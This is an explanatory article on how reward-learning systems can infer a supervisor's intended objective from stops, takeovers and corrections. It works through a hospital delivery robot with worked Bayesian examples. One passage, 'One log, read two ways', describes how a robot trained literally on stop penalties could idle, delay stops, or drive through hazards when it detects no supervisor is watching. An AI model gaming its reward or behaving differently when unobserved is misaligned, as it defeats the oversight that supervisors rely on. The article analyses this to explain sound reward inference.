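# Inferring the Intended Objective from Human Stops and Takeovers

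## What a stop or takeover can say about a goal

When a person stops an automated system or takes over from it, the act is evidence of what they wanted the system to do. Reward learning, a branch of machine learning, uses such acts to estimate the person's objective. Suppose a delivery robot is carrying a parcel down a hospital corridor toward a freshly mopped patch of floor, and the person watching it presses stop. The robot halts two metres short of the water. Nothing has gone wrong yet, and the only new information is that the person chose to stop the robot when they could have let it continue.

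A robot should use what it learns from a stop in later situations too. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), delivery robots meet situations that nobody could list beforehand, and they cannot rely on a person to resolve every one. If a stop at a wet floor changes only what the robot does at that moment, the supervisor will have to stop it again at the next one. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposes that when someone switches off a robot in a panic to avert a disaster, the robot should infer that whatever it was about to do has a very low reward, and should avoid the same disaster in future.

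The supervisor is the person who watches the system and can intervene at any moment. The intended objective is what the supervisor wants the system to achieve. The system cannot observe this objective, which may differ from the one it is pursuing. Suppose the robot's programmers rewarded fast deliveries and forgot about floors. Driving through the water is then correct under the programmed objective, and the stop is evidence that the programmed objective is wrong. Jeon and colleagues treat even a reward written by a designer as one more piece of evidence about what people want. They also point out that designers and users may want different things, and that a system that adapts to its users takes some control away from its designers. That may suit a home robot, but they suggest that the designers of a self-driving car may need to fix some constraints in advance.

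The inferred objective is what the system derives from the supervisor's behaviour, either a single estimate of the objective or a probability distribution over many candidates.

### Stops, takeovers, corrections and doing nothing

An intervention is any act by which the supervisor ends or changes what the system is doing. A stop is the simplest kind because it ends the behaviour without replacing it. It would have been a takeover if the supervisor had used a joystick to drive the robot round the water before handing back control. A correction, such as a push on the robot's side or a call of "keep left", changes what the robot does but leaves it to carry on by itself. Disengagement is the moment at which autonomous operation ends, whether a stop or a takeover follows.

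The supervisor watched and did nothing on the dry stretch of corridor before the wet patch. This non-intervention counts as evidence only because the supervisor could have acted.

| Act | What a good log holds | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The time, the state of the robot and its surroundings, the route it was about to follow, then a stationary robot | What the supervisor would have liked instead, other than a halt |
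| Takeover | The same facts at disengagement, then the supervisor's own actions step by step, then the return of control | The reason for the takeover, unless someone writes it down |
| Correction | The planned motion, the time, and the push or the words | How much of the remaining route the change should affect |
| Non-intervention | Ordinary autonomous steps | Whether the supervisor was paying attention |

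The simplest record of who was in control is a flag on every time step. *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (2021) uses such a flag and treats the step at which it switches on as the time of the intervention. The same flag can be used to track how much help a robot needs. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) divides the number of steps under human control in the last five episodes by the total number of steps in those episodes. This measure is handy but a poor guide to how well the robot is doing. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) warn in *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, that fewer interventions need not mean improvement if failures increase.

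Gao and colleagues ask for much more than a flag. They want separate segments for the autonomous stretch, the human stretch and the resumed autonomous stretch, along with the trigger for the takeover, the robot's proposed and executed actions, and the outcome. In their example of a robot washing a cup, an operator may take over to prevent a drop, reposition the cup or finish the wash, and a learner should draw a different lesson from each. Similarly, in the corridor, a supervisor who reverses the robot away from the water is protecting it, while one who drives it round the water and on to the ward is demonstrating the job. A learner that cannot distinguish these may come to treat reversing as part of delivering parcels.

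Researchers also use the same log in different ways. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes two earlier methods. One treats takeovers both as labels for the correct action and as signs of how much the person trusts the robot. The other converts the start of an intervention into a negative reward.

### Rewards, policies and returns

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The state *s* describes the situation at one moment, such as where the robot is, how fast it is moving, and which parts of the floor are wet. The action *a* is what the robot does next. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions. The policy π gives the probability that the system will take each action in each state.

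A reward function *r*(*s*, *a*) attaches a number to each action in each state. Since a good step now can lead somewhere bad, the quantity to maximise is the discounted return, the sum of rewards along the trajectory with later ones counting for less:

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

Here *r*₀ is the reward at the current step, *r*₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35 percent as much as the same reward now.

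At each step of the learning loop, the system observes the state and picks an action, the environment moves to a new state and supplies a reward, and the system uses the result to adjust its policy.

The action value, or Q-value, also matters a great deal for stops. It is the return the system can expect if it takes a given action now and follows some policy from then on. When the supervisor presses stop, the robot's next step would have taken it a few centimetres further along a dry floor, and the immediate reward for that step may be good. If the robot then keeps to its own policy, the Q-value is low, because that policy leads into the water. If it instead follows the best possible policy after that step, the Q-value (now written Q*) is hardly lower than for any other action, because there is still time to swerve.

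*Q-OIL* (2026) examined records of real human interventions and found that the ratio of the Q* of the robot's action to the Q* of the best available action was nearly the same in states where people intervened and in states where they did not. Instead, people took over after the value of the robot's situation had levelled off or dropped over the preceding steps. One plausible reason is that a good policy can usually recover from a single poor action. Whatever the reason, a takeover may be a response to the robot's behaviour over several steps, in which case a log that begins at the button press omits what the supervisor was reacting to.

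An explicit reward is a number that someone assigns to a state or an action, and training maximises that number as given. Chess has an obvious one, which *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Delivery is harder to score. A programmer might award 10 points for each parcel and deduct a hundredth of a point for every second, but then the robot would lose no points for driving across a wet floor. To add a penalty for water, the programmer would have to decide how many seconds of delay to accept to keep the wheels dry, and then make similar decisions about sleeping patients, trailing cables and people on crutches.

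### Working back from behaviour to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) arose from this difficulty. Ordinary reinforcement learning derives behaviour from a reward function, and IRL does the reverse, according to *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with introducing the problem in 1998. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) defined it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They saw it as a way to acquire a skill from someone who already has it, or to find out what reward a natural system is maximising. Rawat and Rust repeat the remark that reinforcement learning offers no guidance on what reward would train a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. The practical case for IRL is that people can do both tasks even if they could never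 write down such a reward.

Copying what people do, known as behaviour cloning, works well in situations that resemble the examples. Gammelli and colleagues describe a robot that learns to cross a city quickly from an expert's routes. If it only copies the expert, it learns to turn right at a particular intersection but doesn't know what to do at one the expert never visited. If it works out that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, it can plan its own route. Similarly, a robot that copies the stop in the corridor will halt at places resembling this one, while a robot that has inferred a penalty for wet floors can take the other corridor.

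*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) argues, crediting Russell, that a slight change in the environment can make a policy useless while the reward function still applies. Inverse reinforcement learning also works at large scale. Rawat and Rust describe a 360-million-parameter model of travellers' route preferences, estimated from 110 million Google Maps trips, whose recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

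Behaviour only partly reveals an objective, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Even a reward function that is zero everywhere fits, since it makes every course of action equally good. Abbeel and Ng (2004) accepted this limit in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward function, but it produces a policy that performs close to the expert's when measured by that function.

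That could be enough for a robot that never leaves its corridor, but it may not be for one that moves to another building or gets new wheels. The argument that rewards transfer well needs qualifying here. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives conditions under which a recovered reward carries over to any new dynamics (the rules by which actions change the state), but these conditions require at least two experts who act under sufficiently different dynamics. With a single expert, the paper's guarantee covers only small, local changes, and a supervisor with a stop button is a single expert who demonstrates very little.

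### From one act to an estimate

IRL developed around full demonstrations, which seem to offer much more information than a stop. Jeon and colleagues called a stop a very sparse signal and noted that earlier work had not spelled out how to learn a reward from one. They proposed asking what else the person could have done. The choice set is the set of options the person is assumed to have chosen from, and each option stands for something the robot would go on to do. For a demonstration, the choice set contains every route the supervisor could have driven, and for a push, it contains every push the person could have given. For a stop, it contains only two options, halting the robot or leaving it alone. This makes a stop usable as evidence, but the modeller has to guess the choice set because nobody observes it, and a wrong guess can lead to a wrong reward.

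People do not always pick the best option, so the model must allow for error. It usually does so with Boltzmann choice, in which the probability that a person picks option *c* is proportional to exp(β · *r*(*c*)). Here *r*(*c*) is the reward, under the intended objective, of what the robot does if the person picks *c*. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero the choice is random, and as β grows the person almost always picks the best option. Economists have long used the same formula, which they call the logit model, but they explain the randomness differently. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula for a person who settles for an option that is good enough on average. In the economists' version, as Rawat and Rust explain, the person may be choosing perfectly well based on things the analyst cannot see. The difference matters for stops, because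 a supervisor who halts the robot on a dry floor may have been careless or may have seen a nurse about to step out of a doorway.

Bayesian updating uses the supervisor's choice to estimate the reward function. The system starts with a prior, which gives the probability of each candidate reward function before anyone intervenes. It multiplies each prior probability by the probability that a person with that reward function would have acted as the supervisor did, then rescales the results to sum to one, so P(*r* | act) ∝ P(act | *r*) · P(*r*). This raises the probability of candidates under which the act was likely and lowers the probability of the rest. Further acts can be included by multiplying in their probabilities too, provided that each act depends only on the reward function and not on the other acts. The exact calculation is often intractable, so in practice researchers approximate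 it or look for the single reward function that makes the acts most likely. Updating cannot add a reward function that was missing from the original candidates. If none of the robot's candidates involves water, it will attribute the stop to something else.

Any account of learning from interventions has to explain what a system can infer from a stop, how a stop differs from a reward, and when the inferred objective is the one the supervisor intended.

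## A stop as a choice between halting and continuing

A reward function scores what the robot does, so a button press has no reward of its own. Before a system can learn from a stop, someone has to specify what the robot would have done under each of the supervisor's two options. Jeon and colleagues call this mapping from options to behaviour the grounding function. In their model, if the supervisor does nothing, the robot follows the rest of its planned path. If the supervisor switches it off, its path consists of everything it did up to the stop, followed by standing at that spot until the time for the task runs out. The two options come from the off-switch game, a single-decision model in which a person either lets a robot act or switches it off. Jeon and colleagues extended it to tasks with many steps.

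Let *r*(planned) and *r*(halted) be the total rewards of the two paths under one candidate objective. The Boltzmann formula then gives the probability that a supervisor with that objective presses stop:

P(off | *r*) = exp(β · *r*(halted)) / [exp(β · *r*(halted)) + exp(β · *r*(planned))]

Dividing top and bottom by the numerator gives a form that is easier to read:

P(off | *r*) = 1 / (1 + exp(β · [*r*(planned) − *r*(halted)]))

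The stop probability depends only on how much better one path is than the other. The paths are identical up to the stop, so anything the robot gained or lost before then cancels, and the supervisor is comparing the rest of the plan with standing still for the same length of time. If the two are equally good, the stop probability is one half for any β. This is a strange prediction, because people mostly leave a button alone unless they have a reason to press it.

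The Bayesian update weights each candidate objective by this stop probability. As β grows, the stop probability approaches 1 for objectives under which halting is better and 0 for those under which continuing is better. In the limit, a stop implies *r*(halted) ≥ *r*(planned), and the system discards every objective that violates this inequality. This version is simple to compute, but one mistaken press can permanently eliminate the true objective.

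### The delivery robot in numbers

Suppose halting in front of the wet patch is worth 0 and the robot has two candidate objectives, each with a prior probability of one half. Continuing is worth +2 if only speed matters and −3 if wet floors matter.

| | Only speed matters | Wet floors matter |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a stop, β = 1 | 0.12 | 0.95 |
| Probability after a stop, β = 1 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
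| Probability after no stop, β = 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Chance of a stop, β = 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Probability after a stop, β = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.62 |

With β = 1, a supervisor who cares only about speed presses stop with probability 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12. A supervisor who cares about wet floors presses it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 0.95. The equal priors cancel, so after a stop the probability that wet floors matter is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.12), or about 0.89. If the supervisor watches and does nothing, this probability falls to about 0.05. With β = 0.2, the supervisor's choices are much noisier, so a stop raises the probability only to 0.62.

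The result hardly depends on how bad the water is. If continuing is worth −30 instead of −3, the chance of a stop rises from 0.95 to almost exactly 1, and the probability that wet floors matter stays at 0.89 to two decimal places. A stop is therefore good evidence that the plan was worse than halting, but very poor evidence of how much worse. The formula by itself doesn't support the very low reward that Jeon and colleagues would infer from a panicked stop. The panic would have to enter the calculation some other way, for instance through a prior under which disasters are likely near people.

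Under a third candidate objective, water is harmless but the corridor ahead must stay clear because porters are about to bring a patient through. Continuing is worth −3 under this objective too. If all three candidates start with probability one third, a stop raises "wet floors matter" and "keep the corridor clear" to 0.47 each and lowers "only speed matters" to 0.06. The stop is equally likely under the two leading candidates, so ten more stops at the same spot would not change the ratio between their probabilities, but one stop at a wet floor in an empty building would.

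The choice of β matters most when the supervisor makes a mistake. Suppose that only speed matters and the supervisor leans on the button by accident. With two candidate objectives, the robot still gives the true one a probability of 0.38 if it assumes β = 0.2, 0.11 if it assumes β = 1, and about 1 in 22,000 if it assumes β = 5. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) proved in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that, after a poor choice, the likelihood of the true objective falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person chose perfectly, however, the true objective remains among the best-fitting ones however low the assumed β is. They found the same asymmetry in simulated gridworlds, and they advise erring towards a low β.

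They also estimated β directly. They gave a simulated person a known objective, collected a few pieces of feedback, and chose the β that made this feedback most likely. When the simulated person was very noisy, learning with the fitted β worked much better than assuming β = 1. Their simulations covered stops, but their study with seven real users collected only demonstrations and comparisons, so they have no estimate of β for real people using a stop button.

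### What a stop rules out

Jeon and colleagues compare several kinds of feedback in a small grid where a robot has to reach a goal with a rug in the way. The reward has three weights, for going on the rug, for getting it dirty and for reaching the goal. As β goes to infinity, each choice between two paths cuts the space of possible weights in half and rules out one side.

A comparison between a path over the rug and a path around it rules out all the objectives under which going on the rug is good. It gives no information about the goal because both paths end there. A demonstration rules out many more objectives because the person could have driven anywhere. Some of the rejected paths miss the goal and others graze the rug, so the robot can also rule out objectives under which the goal is bad or dirt is good. A correction narrows the weights much as a demonstration does, except for the goal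 weight, because every path the person could have produced with a push still ends at the goal.

Now suppose the supervisor stops the robot at the edge of the rug on its way to the goal. If the robot had continued, it would have crossed the rug and reached the goal. Leaving dirt aside, the stop shows only that these two outcomes together are worth no more than standing still. The rug may be bad enough to outweigh the goal, or the rug may be harmless and the goal bad. A comparison avoids this ambiguity by holding the goal fixed. But if the robot already knows that the goal is good, the stop is stronger evidence, because it shows that the supervisor would give up the delivery to protect the rug. The comparison would come out the same way even if the supervisor disliked the rug only slightly.

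### Stopping when a correction was possible

So far the supervisor could only stop the robot or let it continue. If they could also have nudged it sideways, their decision to stop it instead is further evidence about the intended objective. Jeon and colleagues call this decision the meta-choice and model it in two stages. The person first picks a kind of feedback, then an act of that kind. The first stage uses the Boltzmann formula again, with its own rationality parameter β₀, and scores each kind of feedback by the average reward of the paths it would lead to.

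In the corridor, the meta-choice can break the tie between "wet floors matter" and "keep the corridor clear". Suppose a nudge would have sent the robot round the water and on to the ward. That path is worth +1.5 if wet floors matter and −3 if the corridor must stay clear. Under the simplifying assumptions that each kind of feedback leads to a single path and β₀ = 1, a supervisor worried about water would choose the stop over the nudge with probability 0.18, and one who wanted the corridor clear would do so with probability 0.95. If the two objectives were equally likely before the stop, it raises the probability of "keep the corridor clear" to about 0.84.

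Jeon and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated gridworld with a goal, some lava, a stop button and corrections. In one layout, every correction led through lava, so stopping was the best choice; in the other, a correction was best. They compared a learner that used the meta-choice (the person's choice of which kind of feedback to give) with a naive learner that used only the feedback itself. After a stop in the first layout, the meta-choice learner was more confident that lava was bad. After a correction in the second, it learned more about the importance of the goal, because the person could have stopped the robot and hadn't. It also lost less reward in new environments, and its advantage grew with β₀. At β₀ = 0, where the person picks the kind of feedback at random, the two learners did equally well.

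Jeon and colleagues then gave the learner the wrong β₀, averaging over 50 randomly drawn reward functions. This did a lot of damage when the simulated person chose the kind of feedback at random and the learner assumed the choice was deliberate. When the person chose with moderate care, the learner's beliefs were close to correct even if its β₀ was somewhat off. They conclude that dropping the meta-choice is safer when people are poor at choosing between kinds of feedback.

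A red button is quick to press, while a nudge takes a joystick, some practice and a clear view of the robot. Jeon and colleagues mention that people may trade the quality of their feedback against the effort of giving it, but their experiment leaves effort out. If a supervisor stops the robot because the joystick is out of reach, the stop is not evidence about whether a nudge would have been good enough.

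### Standing still as the alternative

The model assumes that a robot that has been switched off stays where it is. This is nearly true of a slow robot in a corridor, but a car at motorway speed keeps moving, and braking to a halt in its lane creates a new danger. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a paper on what an automated car should do after an emergency stop, describes stopping in a motorway lane as usually unsafe because other traffic is moving so much faster. The right way to halt also depends on the vehicle. According to FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), an entry in an EU-funded glossary of automated driving, a car with a minor sensor fault on a highway may need to steer to the hard shoulder and slow down gently, while a low-speed shuttle with a damaged sensor might halt at once.

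Suppose a car is drifting toward a barrier and continuing is worth −5. A remote supervisor presses stop, and the car pulls onto the hard shoulder, which is worth −1. The system gives equal probability to the supervisor considering it dangerous (−8) or harmless (0) to stand in a live lane. The stop should not change these probabilities, because the car never stood in the lane and the supervisor never expected it to. But if the system models the stop as a choice between standing in the lane and continuing, then with β = 1 a stop has a probability of 0.05 under "dangerous" and 0.99 under "harmless". The system therefore assigns a probability of 95 percent to the supervisor considering it harmless to stand in the lane.

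This error can be large because the model counts the halting spot again for every moment the robot stands there. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the sum of these repeated counts for a robot that stands still indefinitely. With a discount factor of 0.9, the sum equals nine further visits to the halting spot. A delivery robot that halts in a fire door could therefore learn to treat fire doors as good places to wait.

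Supervisors also rarely leave a stopped robot standing until the end of the task. More often, they send it down the other corridor. If continuing is worth +1 and the other corridor is worth +1.5, stopping the robot makes sense even though its plan was acceptable. The model would still count the stop as evidence that continuing was worse than standing still.

The formula can handle these cases. Jeon and colleagues define the grounding function so that an option can lead to a distribution of paths, which lets a modeller replace standing still with whatever actually follows a stop. But the modeller has to know what follows. For cars, the ISO standard *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) classifies the manoeuvres that bring an automated vehicle to a safe stop, including stopping in the lane, and a manufacturer presumably knows which one its stop button triggers. It is much harder to find out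 what a hospital supervisor would have done with the robot after stopping it.

### Whether the supervisor knew the plan

The other path in the formula is the one the robot was going to follow, but the supervisor reacts to where they think it is going. Ghosal and colleagues state the assumption openly: in their model, the person sees the whole planned path and then picks the point at which the robot should stop. If *r*(0:*t*) is the reward the robot collects up to step *t*, the probability of stopping it there is

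P(*t* | *r*) = exp(β · *r*(0:*t*)) / Σₖ exp(β · *r*(0:*k*))

where the sum runs over every possible stopping point *k*, including the end of the path. The task ends at the stop, so the robot never has to stand anywhere. But the supervisor now needs to know even more about the plan, because they are choosing the best of all its stopping points.

In the corridor, the supervisor may be wrong about the robot's plan. Suppose the robot has already decided to turn off before the water and take a dry side corridor, and the supervisor, who cannot see this, stops it. The supervisor thought they were choosing between halting and driving through the water, but the robot assumes the choice was between halting and taking the side corridor. If one of its candidate objectives penalises noise in the side corridor, the robot will treat the stop as evidence for that objective and learn to avoid the route its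 supervisor would have liked best.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when a robot is wrong about a person's options. The worst kind of error they classified matches the side-corridor example. The robot's version of the choice set includes a best option that the person's lacks, and omits an option the person was considering. The person's choice can then be the worst of the options the robot thinks they had, so the robot infers the opposite of the true objective. In simulated gridworlds, this kind of error reduced reward by 2.06 units on average, compared with 0.23 or less for the two most similar kinds. They used only demonstrations, but stops may be more vulnerable because the choice set has just two options, so one mistake replaces half of it.

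Showing the supervisor the plan, for example as a line on a screen, would remove much of the problem. The alternative is to model what the supervisor expected. Jeon and colleagues do this for punishment, which they interpret as a preference for the expected path over the one the robot took, and the same idea works for stops. Suppose the supervisor thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the robot will drive through the water and a 60 percent chance that it will take the side corridor, which is worth +1 whether or not wet floors matter. Letting the robot continue is then worth −0.6 on average if wet floors matter and +1.4 if only speed matters. With even priors and β = 1, a stop now raises the probability that wet floors matter to 0.77 instead of 0.89. The evidence is weaker because the supervisor may have stopped a robot that was about to turn.

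*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026), a method for learning one reward function from several kinds of feedback, leaves out the planned path. In its model, the chance of a stop depends on how far the robot's actions so far have fallen short of the best available ones, measured by Q*. This suits a supervisor who has seen what the robot did and can only guess what it will do next. It also seems closer to the takeovers in the Q-OIL records, which followed several disappointing steps. In MAVRL's simulations, however, a mistake one step back counted only a tenth as much as a current one, so the simulated supervisors reacted almost entirely to the latest action, apparently unlike the real people in the Q-OIL records.

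The model also poorly explains a stop when the robot is still two metres from the water. The robot's latest step loses almost nothing in Q*, because it can still swerve, so the stop appears to be random. Treating the stop as a choice between halting and continuing explains it easily, provided the supervisor guessed the robot's plan correctly.

### Stops alongside other feedback

Larian and colleagues use the formula of Jeon and colleagues unchanged and combine stops with demonstrations, comparisons and corrections. They take β to the limit, so each piece of feedback becomes one or more inequalities, and they measure how much of the space of possible weights remains. In a small grid with two features, they gave a learner between 1 and 20 randomly chosen pieces of feedback of a single kind. Stops left the largest region however many pieces the learner received, and after the first few they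 removed little more. Demonstrations left the smallest, and a single one often reduced the region to a thin wedge. Stops removed less partly because a stop compares two versions of the same path, so it can only involve features that appear along that path.

Stops did better in a second set of grids, where a heavy penalty for entering lava dominated the objective. With randomly chosen feedback, a learner given stops lost less reward in new layouts than one given comparisons. The stops clustered just before the robot entered the lava, while two randomly chosen paths seldom differed in whether they touched it. This is encouraging for safety supervision, since people are likely to stop a robot just before the thing they most want to avoid. When Larian and colleagues instead selected the most informative layouts and feedback, demonstrations needed 5.5 layouts on average and stops needed 12. In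 one set of maps covering 50 layouts, the average loss of reward was 0.188 for stops and zero for the other three kinds of feedback.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes emergency stops as supplementary feedback, which cannot produce a reward model without another kind of feedback. Results from Baur and colleagues suggest that this is slightly too strict. On their scale, 0 is random behaviour and 100 is roughly the best possible. Using 256 simulated stops alone produced policies that scored 84 in a grid with a cliff, 90 in a grid with a single distant reward, and only 46 in a grid with traps. A single demonstration scored 80 and 95 in the first two grids. Hundreds of stops can be enough in a simple world, but few supervisors would tolerate a robot that needed that many.

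Other feedback also protects the learner against a wrong model of stops. Baur and colleagues simulated supervisors who stopped the robot far less readily than the learner assumed. In the cliff grid, the score fell from 84 to 29 with stops alone but stayed at 100 with preferences, demonstrations and ratings added.

Both 2026 papers treat pieces of feedback as independent once the objective is fixed, and neither models the meta-choice, the human's choice of which kind of feedback to give. Jeon and colleagues consider independence reasonable when an experimenter decides which kind to request, as in these simulations, but a supervisor with both a stop button and a joystick makes that decision themselves.

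## How a stop differs from an explicit reward

An explicit reward is the quantity a learner is trained to maximise, so the learner can use it without knowing who supplied it or why. A stop is evidence about the supervisor's objective, so the learner also needs a model of the supervisor to interpret it. For example, a delivery robot can start training at once if a programmer deducts three points whenever its wheels get wet, but if a supervisor presses the stop button in front of a puddle, the robot first has to infer what the stop implies about the supervisor's objective.

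### The differences in the corridor

A supervisor presses the same button whether the robot is heading for a puddle or a flight of stairs, so a stop does not show how serious the problem was. An explicit reward that deducts three points for wet wheels and adds ten for a parcel specifies how the two compare. Anyone who trains on stops directly has to make up a penalty, and the choice changes the robot's behaviour. Suppose a parcel earns 10 points and the robot resumes its route after every stop. If each stop deducts 1 point, delivering a parcel is still worthwhile after nine stops. If each stop deducts 100 points, the robot should stay in the depot whenever the chance of a single stop exceeds 10 percent.

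The penalty for wet wheels also applies whatever the robot is carrying, because a reward function puts every outcome on one scale. A stop depends only on how the rest of the plan compares with halting. If the robot is carrying blood for an emergency operation, standing still might be worth −4 while driving through the water is still worth −3. With β = 1, the chance of a stop falls from 0.95 to 0.27, even though the supervisor dislikes wet wheels just as much.

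Supervisors stop a better robot less often, even when their goal has not changed. Once the robot has learned to drive round puddles, months may pass without a stop. If it keeps re-estimating its reward from recent logs, its estimated penalty for water will shrink and it may start driving through puddles again. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) argue that the true reward is part of the task and should not change with the policy. The formula for stops meets this requirement because it treats the robot's plan as a separate input, so the chance of a stop can vary with the plan while the objective stays fixed.

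The log also lacks the outcome that the supervisor was trying to prevent. The robot might have skidded or it might have swerved in time, but the log records the same stop in either case. A programmed penalty, by contrast, applies after the wheels get wet, when a sensor can confirm it. Without the outcome, the number of stops is an unreliable measure of safety. California requires developers of self-driving cars to report miles per disengagement, but Knox and colleagues point out that safety drivers who step in more readily can lower this figure while raising miles per collision.

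People also take time to react. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho et al., 2017) puts the typical delay between an event and a person's feedback on it at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second covers 0.3 to 1.2 metres in that time. The decision at fault may have come much earlier, such as when the robot chose this corridor a minute before. A programmed penalty can also come long after the decision that led to it, but it coincides with the outcome it scores.

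A reward function takes no human effort once it is running, whereas a stop interrupts the supervisor and delays the parcel. The model can account for this effort by subtracting a penalty from the value of pressing the button. In the earlier example with two candidate objectives and β = 1, a penalty of 2 means a stop raises the probability that wet floors matter to 0.98 instead of 0.89. The penalty also weakens the evidence when the supervisor does nothing. The probability then falls to 0.21 instead of 0.05, because the supervisor may have disliked the plan but not enough to act.

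Finally, a reward function gives a score even in buildings the robot has never entered, although its score for an icy loading ramp won't reflect the ice if the programmers didn't account for it. A stop concerns one plan at one place. It may or may not affect what the robot does on the ramp, depending on whether the candidate objectives describe the puddle as a slippery surface, as water, or as a spot on the map.

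### One log, read two ways

Suppose that over three days the robot logs two stops and one uneventful trip. It considers three candidate objectives, each with a prior probability of one third: only speed matters, wet floors matter, or the robot should keep out of corridor A. Halting is always worth 0. Continuing is worth −3 where it violates the objective and +2 otherwise, and β = 1. The last three columns show how likely the supervisor's response was under each candidate.

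| Event | Literal reward | Only speed matters | Wet floors matter | Keep out of corridor A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, corridor A, wet: stop | −1 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Tuesday, corridor A, dry: no stop | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| Wednesday, lobby, wet: stop | −1 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Probability after all three | | 0.015 | 0.978 | 0.007 |

Suppose the log is treated literally as a reward function, with −1 for each stop and 0 for everything else. The highest possible return is then 0, and any behaviour that never leads to a stop achieves it. Driving round the water is optimal, but so is idling in the depot all day if the supervisor tolerates it, or driving through the water when nobody is watching. If a stop is unavoidable, the robot also gets a higher return by delaying it, because discounting shrinks later penalties.

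Idling is optimal under this reward, but a trained robot won't necessarily idle. Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, objects to treating reward as a goal. He argues that reward signals often act more like a learning rate for each data point, setting how strongly training on that point changes the system. A robot that never tries idling during training may never learn to do it. Still, under the literal reading, a delivery earns no more reward than a day in the depot, so training doesn't favor deliveries.

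The same log, read as evidence, leaves little doubt that wet floors matter. Monday's stop could have been because of the water or the corridor, but Tuesday's dry trip and the stop in the lobby point to the water. The robot can now avoid wet floors on a storey it has never visited.

A literal learner can generalise too. If its inputs include how wet the floor is, it can learn to expect −1 near water in a new building. But it has learned to predict button presses, so if it can detect that no supervisor is there to press the button, as on a night shift, it has no reason to avoid the water. The robot that inferred a penalty for wet floors would still avoid them.

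Treating stops as evidence depends on what the programmers supply, however. This robot makes deliveries instead of idling because all three candidate objectives already assign a value of +2 to permitted travel. It did not learn that value from the two stops.

### When a person supplies the number

The contrast between a stop and an explicit reward is less sharp when a person supplies the reward, for example by turning a dial to praise or punish the learner. MacGlashan and colleagues found that the scores people give depend on how the learner has behaved before, even though these scores look like explicit rewards.

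Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green squares. They scored each step on a slider from −50 to 50. The experimenters told them that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and the dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third round every dog took the same route, a detour that avoided the green squares but was longer than necessary. People who had been training a bad dog gave the first step an average of +9.8, while those with an alright dog gave it −18.3 and those with a good dog gave it −10.8. A fixed reward function would have given that step the same score in all three groups.

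To explain this, MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles the advantage function:

A^π(*s*, *a*) = Q^π(*s*, *a*) − V^π(*s*)

Here Q^π is the Q-value under the learner's current policy π, and V^π is the return from following that policy from the start. The advantage is positive when an action improves on what the learner usually does, and it shrinks to zero as the learner adopts the action. This explains why trainers might praise a detour from a bad dog and punish the same detour from a good one. It explains less well why people punished the alright dog, which did exactly what it had done before and so had an advantage of zero. They were apparently also comparing the dog's behavior with the route they wanted to teach.

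Like a stop, praise is therefore relative, but to an expectation in the trainer's head instead of to a halt.

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) is a method for learning from such scores. According to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), it assumes that the trainer has an internal function that assigns −1, 0 or +1 to each action in each state. The learner estimates this function and picks the action with the highest estimate. It doesn't plan ahead because, as *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) explains, TAMER assumes that the trainer has already considered the long-term consequences. A component that *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019) calls the credit assigner accounts for the trainer's reaction time. TAMER thus includes a simple model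 of the trainer. One version with a deep neural network outperformed its human trainers at the task.

But TAMER's model doesn't account for the learner's current policy, so praise can make a robot unlearn the behavior being praised. MacGlashan and colleagues trained a small wheeled robot to stay still whenever it saw a ball and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. They taught it to stay still with many rapid rewards, which added up to a large total. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave it a single reward. The robot then drove forward, because that reward was smaller than the earlier total and lowered the estimated value of staying still below the value of driving.

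Their own algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), avoids this by using feedback to adjust the policy directly, so any positive score strengthens the action. It learned five behaviours on the same robot, each in under two minutes. The trainer was one of the paper's authors, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would work with an ordinary user.

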